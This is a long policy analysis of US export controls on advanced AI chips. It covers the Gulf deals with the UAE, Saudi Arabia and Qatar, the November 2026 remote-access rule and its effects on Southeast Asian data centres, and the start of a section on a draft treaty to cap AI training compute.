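President Trump was in the Gulf that week. In Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls the company. G42 is building the first phase, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI in partnership with Oracle, Cisco,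 Nvidia and SoftBank, according to G42 (2025).

Early reports summarised by EnterpriseAM put the allowance under discussion for the UAE at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth of them for G42. If those chips matched the B200, the full allowance would equal 1.15 million H100s a year, 23 times the UAE's old three-year quota.

In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first Nvidia licences under the deal, in October 2025, covered chips only for American companies with data centres in the UAE, not for G42, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported.

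A month later, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor whether they did.

The department didn't publish those requirements, unlike the terms of the Diffusion Rule, which applied to everyone. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) urges the department to publish them, mainly because investors need to know what they must comply with. He suggests that clear standards should cover physical security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the two governments and the companies from judging whether the conditions are strict or whether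 G42 has met them.

The Gulf agreements kept one of the Diffusion Rule's preferences. If G42 gets a fifth of the UAE's chips, other operators, mainly American, get the rest, much as universal operators would have run most of the large sites under the rule. But the 7% limit per country is gone, so an American cloud company can now build as much in Abu Dhabi as it can power and afford.

### Chips without licences

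In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for most of the UAE's likely buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE out of two restricted country groups and into A:5, which consists mostly of close allies. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only A:5 member outside the international regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in A:5.

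The UAE government can now receive advanced chips without a licence, and so can G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight named American companies, among them Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI. The investment fund MGX still needs licences, but BIS has promised to review its applications favourably. The UAE government's exemption doesn't cover state-owned companies or contractors, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

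Under the rule quoted by the law firm Skadden, G42 and Core42 could lose their exemption if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 10, 2027". Another law firm, Steptoe, gives the expiry date as 6 April. The condition is unusual but clearly useful to Washington, because the US government can claim authority over an American company's conduct anywhere. It could also help G42 if becoming American means moving its headquarters to the United States, since the company might then qualify for the exemption for American firms in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

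The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its proxies, including during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and Emirati investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She also cited reported concerns that sensitive technology could be diverted to China.

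The loss of case-by-case review matters even if the UAE is trustworthy today. With a licence, BIS can attach conditions to a shipment and refuse the next one if the buyer breaks them. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room to debate companies such as G42, whose licences had been contentious partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers. BIS can still take G42 off the list, but that is a drastic step against a partner that is hosting OpenAI, and harder to take than delaying one order.

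### From approvals to working machines in Abu Dhabi

| Stage | What had happened by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 (November 2025); no licence needed since July 2026 |
| Delivered | A first shipment (announced in May 2026), of unpublished size |
| Built | Two buildings for 200 megawatts |
| Running | No published number; commissioning just beginning |

The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery at a conference, according to SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026). The chips arrived about six months after approval. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that on 8 December, G42's data-centre company Khazna said the first two buildings were complete and entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers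 before customers move in. The campus was therefore probably doing little or no work for OpenAI yet. Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

The approved chips are too few to fill the two buildings. If each GB300 counts as one GPU, 35,000 of them equal about 80,000 H100s and need about 65 megawatts at Abilene's efficiency, or 70 megawatts at the 500,000 chips per gigawatt that Soliman uses. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs. If the Commerce Department meant those modules, they would need about 130 megawatts, still well short of the buildings' 200 megawatts.

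This makes it hard to accept the claim in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) that the approval covered the campus's first phase, unless "first phase" meant only part of the first 200 megawatts. Since July, G42 and OpenAI have been able to import the rest of the chips without a licence. Once full, the buildings would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of Abilene's capacity and less than half of the estimate for Nusajaya. In late 2026, Johor was well ahead of Abu Dhabi in data centres already open, though Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt plan gets far more attention than Nusajaya.

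### Missiles, mountains and a change of plan

The Iran war gave companies a new reason to hesitate about the Gulf. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

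The UAE now seems likely to build the later phases of the campus as a network of data centres around the country instead of on one site of 26 square kilometres, four people told the news agency. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase will probably continue where it is, with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the project's specifics were under continuous review.

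Other companies said little had changed. Nvidia's Ruth Berry said in October that the company's plans for the Middle East "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the two finished buildings show that work continued. The cost of the later phases is much less certain. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of what the war would cost a site in the UAE probably excludes the cost of digging into a mountain.

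Dispersal would also make the chips harder to count, because inspectors would have more sites to visit. Satellite estimates like Epoch AI's would be harder to make for underground halls, although the halls would still have to release their heat outside. The war also gave Washington a reason to drop the licences, so it may have weakened outside oversight in two ways.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia got a less generous deal. Its buyers still need licences, and the 35,000 GB300s approved for Humain would use only 1–2% of the more than 6 gigawatts the company wants to build. The Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* reported in September 2026 that Humain says the plan is on schedule despite the war and hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Epoch AI's standard rate for AI data centres, that would pay for about 66 megawatts, nearly as much as the approved chips would need.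 Unless Humain can borrow several times what it raises, its firm plans amount to about a hundredth of its target.

Qatar's agreement is the newest. On 23 November 2026 the US government approved exports worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that the deal covers 300,000 advanced chips, up to 200,000 of which will go into American-owned data centres in Qatar. If all 300,000 are Blackwell chips, they equal about 690,000 H100s, or 14 times the quota Qatar would have had.

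On paper, these agreements give the US government more influence than it has in Malaysia, because each Gulf government has made promises to Washington and American firms will operate most of the machines. But that influence depends on political relationships. A president who wanted to reduce the number of chips in the Gulf would have to go back on agreements with governments that host American troops and invest heavily in the United States.

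### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

While the Trump administration was making deals in the Gulf, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 headquarters requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. The requirement had been in a section of the regulations about particular users. In January 2025, BIS used the Diffusion Rule to move it, for these chips, into another section as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could argue that the old one had lapsed too.

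On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau still need a licence everywhere outside the United States. BIS reasoned that this requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule didn't affect it.

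The guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules to keep using and servicing chips already in place "until further notice". This avoided sudden shutdowns, but it also meant that a Chinese subsidiary that had bought chips during the year when the rules were in doubt could probably keep running them.

The loophole was probably smaller than it looked. In January 2026, a BIS rule had already repeated that the agency would presume denial of licences for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which would make no sense if they didn't need licences. ByteDance's plan with Aolani, reported in March, also relied on a non-Chinese company to buy the chips. If ByteDance had been confident that it could buy B200s for Malaysia itself, it would have had less reason to depend on a small cloud company. Smaller Chinese firms and less careful dealers may have taken more risks.

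### H200s for China

The January rule is better known for opening a legal route into China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits admit Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit. They exclude Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

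An exporter has to certify several things to qualify:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and chip factories will not divert capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States.
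- The Chinese buyer will screen its customers to keep prohibited users from gaining remote access.

The exporter must also list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or with a parent company there.

The 50% limit could still allow a lot of computing power. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to sell 500,000 to China, which would raise China's January 2026 stock of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by a third. That increase is somewhat smaller than the median estimate of what smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, but one application can cover many chips.

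Supporters of such sales argue that they earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers using American technology, while the best chips stay out of reach. One objection is that China is short of computing power, so even second-best chips would help its developers catch up. The H200's fast memory also makes it more useful for running models than its TPP suggests. Unlike smuggling, legal sales let BIS learn where the chips are and who uses them.

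BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips if they were going to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. So in early 2026, ByteDance could apply to buy H200s for a data centre in China, but its Singapore subsidiary could expect a refusal if it ordered them for Johor. Yet ByteDance could generally rent faster B300s in Johor without a licence, and their owner didn't have to give BIS a list of remote users, as exporters of H200s to China did. In November 2026, BIS responded to that gap with new restrictions on chips in other companies' data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

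## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

US export law used to treat renting a chip differently from buying one. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that its regulations didn't cover computing capacity provided over a network. It took the same position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

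The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, adds two licence requirements. The remote-access control covers data centres anywhere outside the United States and depends on who their customers are. The five-country control covers chips destined for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS issued both as an interim final rule, which binds companies at once, but the terms could still change because the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

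### When a data centre's customers trigger a licence

Under the remote-access control, a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows the site will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS also expects sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

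BIS will decide applications case by case, without the presumption of refusal that applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

The number of chips that reaches the threshold depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 330 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 220 |

The B300's figure is so high because TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. For the B300 that is 4 bits, at which each chip in a standard eight-GPU server performs about 13,500 trillion operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed, so an operator with B300s reaches the threshold at only about 500 H100-equivalents. The B300s needed to reach it would fill 28 servers and use less than half a megawatt, while DayOne's Nusajaya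 campus has an estimated 473 megawatts.

The threshold of about 760 H100s is far below what a developer needs to train a leading model. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The rule therefore covers sites that run models for users or train small ones. Even the roughly 2,400 chips that the Chinese engineers with hard drives rented in Malaysia would have been about three times the threshold if they were H100s.

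### An operator with three customers

Suppose a company has one data centre in Johor and another on the Indonesian island of Batam, and rents H100s to three customers.

| Customer | Chips | TPP | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer based in Hangzhou | 400 in Johor | 6.3 million | Yes |
| Singaporean cloud company that rents them on to a developer in Shenzhen | 500 on Batam | 7.9 million | Yes, as indirect supply |
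| Malaysian bank | 3,000 in Johor | 47.4 million | No |

The Chinese developers use 14.2 million TPP across the two sites, but neither site reaches the 12 million threshold by itself. The operator is over the threshold only if the sites are "linked", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. In that case, the operator needs a licence for chips that will serve these customers.

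Morrison Foerster reads the rule as counting supply to all customers from D:5 countries and Macau together. The rule's introduction refers to supply to "an entity", so an operator might argue that each customer counts separately. This customer would then be under the threshold even with linked sites. BIS could settle the point after the comment period.

Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the Shenzhen developer used its chips only to suggest products in a shopping app, they would probably be exempt and the total would fall to 6.3 million TPP. If the Hangzhou developer replaced its 400 H100s with 400 B300s, it would use about 21.6 million TPP by itself.

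An operator could stay under the threshold by spreading Chinese customers over many unlinked sites, but this wouldn't help much with training, because chips that can't work together can't train one large model. ByteDance's plan with Aolani involved about 36,000 B200s, or 1.3 billion TPP, which would have to be split across at least 108 separate sites. Answering users' requests is easier to divide, because each site can run its own copy of a finished model.

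### Existing customers and the exemption for recommendation systems

Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep supplying those customers. The rule's text requires them to have the licence by then, although some news reports describe the date as a deadline for applying. An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. One executive told the *Financial Times* that there was no guidance on how to apply, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

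The control also applies when a data centre changes customers. For example, if a hall full of GPUs serves a Malaysian bank, the owner or operator needs a licence before switching it to a Chinese developer.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users, because it doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. This could matter more to ByteDance than to any other company. The stated uses of the space it rents from DayOne are video services and e-commerce, which involve a lot of recommendations. If ByteDance mainly runs recommender systems at Nusajaya, most of the campus could operate as before.

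The exemption will be hard to police because the same GPU can switch between ranking videos and training a language model. An inspector would need usage logs, which the tenant often controls, and would have to work out from them what kind of model was running. A landlord such as DayOne is in a poor position to check. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, but it also gives a Chinese company a legitimate reason to have thousands of advanced chips in one place.

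### Whom the five-country licence favours

The five-country control applies even to buyers with no Chinese customers. A buyer in Malaysia, for example, needs a licence even if it serves only Malaysians, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Before the rule, neither Microsoft nor Malaysia's YTL needed a licence to install Nvidia chips in Johor. Under the rule, only YTL needs one. A neocloud has to order chips, find customers and borrow money at about the same time, so waiting for a licence puts it at a disadvantage against an American competitor, even if BIS eventually grants one.

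The exemption doesn't extend to the remote-access control. If Oracle wanted to add GPUs in Johor to rent to ByteDance for training language models, it would need a licence for any site above the threshold. Lenders have asked PaleBlueDot, a neocloud based in Palo Alto, California, whether it needs a licence for a site it plans in South Korea for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report. South Korea isn't one of the five countries and PaleBlueDot is American, so only the site's Chinese customer could make a licence necessary.

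American cloud companies have a further advantage at home. BIS describes the remote-access control as covering overseas data centres, so it appears not to apply to a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Virginia, because nobody has exported those chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would clarify that export controls can cover some foreign access to computing in the United States.

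One reasonable security argument for favouring American firms is that the US government can demand their records and prosecute their executives. But the location of a firm's headquarters is an imperfect guide to whether chips will be diverted. In the case that now includes Megaspeed, two of the people prosecutors accuse of sending servers to China worked for Supermicro, an American company.

A data-centre landlord that doesn't buy chips needs no licence itself, but it loses rent if its tenant can't get one. It may then find an American tenant to take the space. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has Chinese owners or tenants, and that the share is over 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand. The upper limit for the four countries is 63%, which assumes that every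 unknown tenant is Chinese.

### How US law reaches a chip in Malaysia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts what people may do with a rented chip, but it has not declared that renting one is an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to regulate the export of items under US jurisdiction, their "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. BIS can also list foreign end uses that threaten national security and restrict supply for them. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) cites these powers for a separate rule.

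American products stay under US jurisdiction wherever they go. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, but the "foreign direct product rule" extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods that depend on certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced AI chip does. BIS kept this rule's worldwide scope for AI chips. It also barred companies from using the usual exception for foreign products with only a little American content, so a Taiwanese manufacturer can't exempt a GPU from the rules by building it into a server.

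Under US regulations, changing an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country counts as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. A Malaysian operator that takes 1,000 H100s away from a bank and rents them to a developer in Hangzhou therefore needs a US licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale.

The argument is weaker for chips that were already serving Chinese customers. An operator that continues an old contract changes neither the end use nor the user, so it is hard to say what it transfers. BIS seems to have chosen its words with this in mind. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", not penalties for continuing those contracts. Morrison Foerster says some of the agency's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

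An operator could also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill's passage partly to a perceived gap in BIS's powers. If BIS already had power over remote access, Congress would have less reason to grant it. The government's best reply is that the 2018 act expressly covers end uses, and that supplying a Chinese developer is an end use of the chip. That reply is persuasive for new chips and new customers, but less so for old contracts.

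### An operator that needs no more American chips

A ban on new GPUs would at first have little effect on a Southeast Asian operator that ignores the February deadline if its building is already full and it doesn't want to expand. The US government also can't enter the building or turn off the machines.

BIS can go further and put the operator on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, or temporarily prohibit exports to it. Either step would normally cut off American spare parts, software updates and network equipment as well as new GPUs, making the operator's installed chips harder to keep running.

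Other companies could do more immediate damage by refusing to deal with the operator. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that after Washington listed Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. An operator that rents its hall could lose it without any American official visiting the site. Its lenders might also want their loans repaid.

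BIS can also put pressure on the host country. It says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and the consequences could include restrictions on imports from the country, new licence requirements for chips and a worse status in the export-control system. Malaysia sells a lot of electronics to the United States, so it could lose far more than one data centre. This pressure would be less effective on a government that traded little with the United States, and on an operator whose landlord and lenders were Chinese.

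### Shipments, loans and rents by early December

Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with its chips, to stop deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The two companies then told buyers that their orders wouldn't ship, according to a *Financial Times* report of 26 November summarised in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026). Two days later, an industry insider told Yicai Global that the halt was temporary.

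The halt seems to have begun almost as soon as the rule took effect. Thailand Business News' *Southeast Asia’s AI Data Centre Boom Faces Nvidia Supply Disruptions* (2026), last edited on 21 November, already described disrupted shipments. BIS allowed a 30-day grace period for some goods already in transit, so Nvidia may have stopped more shipments than the rule required while it worked out which buyers needed licences.

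Lenders became cautious just as quickly:

| Borrower | Location | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zankore | Indonesia | up to $3.1 billion | Plan to share the loan among more lenders stalled; nothing drawn |
| PaleBlueDot | South Korea | about $600 million | Lenders asking whether the site needs a licence |
| Aolani | Southeast Asia | about $500 million | Banks halted loans |
| Unnamed company with many Chinese clients | Malaysia | not published | Lenders delayed a loan extension |

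AsiaOne reports the first two cases, AIAIAI.FYI reports the loans to Aolani, and Yicai Global reports the delayed extension in Malaysia. Zankore's difficulties are striking because Nvidia itself is one of the project's developers, along with Nokia and the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Zankore's lenders want to know whether it can legally receive the chips and rent them out remotely, and what happens if the US government later withdraws a licence.

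Bloomberg counted four loans, together worth $7.8 billion, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). That is about a fifth of the $36.9 billion that borrowers in Asia Pacific raised for data centres in 2026 up to 2 December. Reportedly, none of the four deals had collapsed. Some of these loans may also be in the table, so adding the $7.8 billion to the table's amounts could count them twice.

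Borrowing for AI projects had already become much more expensive in October, so the rule wasn't the only reason for lenders to worry. But Manoj Purush, a Singapore-based lawyer at Reed Smith, told Reuters that lenders in Asia may require a borrower to show a US licence before it can draw money for chips. General worries about AI debt wouldn't explain that condition. Total lending for data centres in Asia Pacific was still 45% higher than in 2025.

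Rental prices are harder to interpret. The hourly price of a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index from the start-up Liquid Compute cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). BIS announced the rule in the middle of that period, so part of the 7% fall may have come before the announcement. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. The sellers' behaviour is stronger evidence. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said neoclouds in Asia that had been supplying Chinese companies had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers. Jain didn't name any of the sellers, and his company would profit from this trade because it is building an exchange for such capacity.

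Malaysia's figures on approved investment don't yet show any effect of the rule, because they cover only the first nine months of 2026, before it appeared. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment the government approved in that period. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that companies in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for "may not happen". He also said that operators had reserved more electricity than they needed to fix its price, and had kept half of it for Chinese clients they hoped to win. Some of that capacity would therefore probably never have existed even without the rule.

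### How governments responded

Malaysia has chosen to cooperate. It told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the rule, Stan reports, and its trade ministry promised action against anyone who broke the law. Malaysia had already started tightening its own checks on Nvidia chips in March 2025, at Washington's request, but telling data centres to follow an American rule about their customers is new.

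Singapore was more reserved and said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singapore had begun investigating Megaspeed long before the rule. If it still declines to enforce other countries' export controls, BIS will have to rely on companies there complying in order to get more chips.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS filed the rule for publication (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The trade truce between the US and China expires on 10 January 2027, as does BIS's suspension of a separate rule that would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Washington could therefore loosen or delay the remote-access control as part of a wider bargain, particularly since China can restrict exports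 of rare earths. Lawmakers in Congress, however, want to include further export controls in the annual defence bill (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026).

### How much computing power China could lose

Supporters of the rule argue that banning the sale of a chip achieves little if the same customer can rent it. The Institute for Security and Technology calls renting through the cloud "a path of least resistance" around controls on physical exports. The rule also narrows a gap in the January 2026 policy on H200s, which had left customers able to rent faster chips in Johor.

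The think tank Institute for Progress estimates that rented computing abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027, according to Garcia Herrero, who adds that two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia. If that demand matches actual use, the region provides

0.23 × 2/3 ≈ 15%

of the computing power available to Chinese companies. This is the most they could lose there at present, and the exemption for recommendation systems and any licences that BIS grants would reduce it. Total AI compute in the world grows enough to replace such a loss in about two months, though China's supply probably grows more slowly because of the controls.

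The loss would be more serious for training than it appears from these percentages. Rented sites can have B300s, which Chinese companies can't legally buy, and a developer can use them together in one large cluster. If Asian neoclouds sell the same capacity to American companies, those companies would gain the compute that Chinese companies lose, widening the gap between the two countries. That would suit a policy of preserving the American lead, but it wouldn't reduce the total compute in use.

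### Checks, smuggling and Chinese chips

BIS may not have enough staff to apply the rule. Malaysia alone has 117 projects, and a single site can have several layers of customers. For each project, officials would need to know who rents the chips, who rents from that customer, where the final user's parent company is based and whether the work is a recommendation system. If BIS doesn't have the staff, honest operators will wait months for a licence while dishonest ones hide their customers behind a Singaporean company. A delay can have the same effect as a refusal, because an operator may be unable to draw the loan that pays for its chips until it has a licence.

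Lenders may do some of this work for BIS, since they have money at stake and can demand to see contracts that a foreign official has no right to see. Purush says data-centre operators may also start asking customers to name the final users and report changes. But a bank mainly wants to avoid legal trouble and get its loan back, so it may refuse to fund any project with Chinese customers, including those that would qualify for a licence or an exemption.

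Demand could also move outside the five countries. A buyer in a country with no licence requirement of its own, such as Japan, needs a licence only if the seller knows that the buyer has Chinese customers, so a company that conceals them would have an easier time there than in Malaysia. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland could fall under the rule, so sellers and lenders haven't ignored this possibility.

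Smuggling is a more troubling outlet. Stan reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. Aolani expected to pay about $69,000 per B200, or $560,000 for eight, so a smuggler may be able to sell a server for around six times what a legal buyer pays. That $3.4 million would rent eight B300s for more than six years at the November price. Some of the premium probably existed before the rule. But if Chinese companies can no longer rent, more of them will be willing to pay it, and neoclouds that have lost their Chinese customers may want to sell hardware at the same time. AIAIAI.FYI cites a CNBC report that resale listings of Nvidia GPUs have risen since BIS announced the rule.

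For US security, a smuggled chip is worse than a rented one. A foreign operator can end a rental contract if the US government demands it, and it keeps records of who used the machine. Once a chip has been smuggled into China, the US cannot have access cut off or check who used it. The rule will help US policy only if it reduces renting by much more than it increases smuggling. That is plausible, because moving tens of thousands of GPUs secretly is much harder than signing a lease.

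The argument over Chinese chips depends on the time frame. Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55% to 75% below the H100, according to Garcia Herrero, so replacing one H100 would take between two and four of them. Huawei and Cambricon also have to share the limited capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, with companies that make chips for phones and cars. Chinese developers therefore can't replace the computing power they rent in Malaysia within a year or so, and few chips will be left for Malaysian operators who want an alternative to Nvidia.

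BIS has also made it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made by companies other than SMIC. A manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The new rule gives it fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent is in a country subject to licence requirements. A Chinese company would therefore find it harder to have TSMC make its AI chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

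The critics have a stronger case over the longer term. A senior industry insider told Yicai Global that China's internet companies would build new computing centres with domestic servers next year, even if this was slower and earned less, because none of them dares to fall behind. Each of those orders gives Huawei and Cambricon money and experience that they wouldn't get from a company renting B300s in Johor. Malaysia and Singapore have also learned that Washington can stop their chip deliveries within days, so they have a reason to want a second supplier once a good one exists.

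## Could governments cap AI computing when it is spread across many countries?

A safety cap on AI computing would have to cover nearly every large computing site in the world, including those in the countries that enforce it. Its supporters fear that companies will build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it, and they believe this would be as dangerous in Malaysia as in Texas. Export controls, by contrast, can keep chips from a rival without limiting how much the United States builds.

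People have been drafting treaties to cap AI computing for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that governments lack the political will to adopt the agreement. But they give numbers and deadlines, so readers can check how well the plan would work with chips in many countries.

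### What the draft treaty would limit

The draft limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

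These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights was 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Better algorithms also cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

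Inspectors can't count operations from outside a building, so the draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them to registered sites where necessary, and submit a list of their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Inspectors could watch the sites with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

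If someone suspected a hidden site, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of a formal request. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

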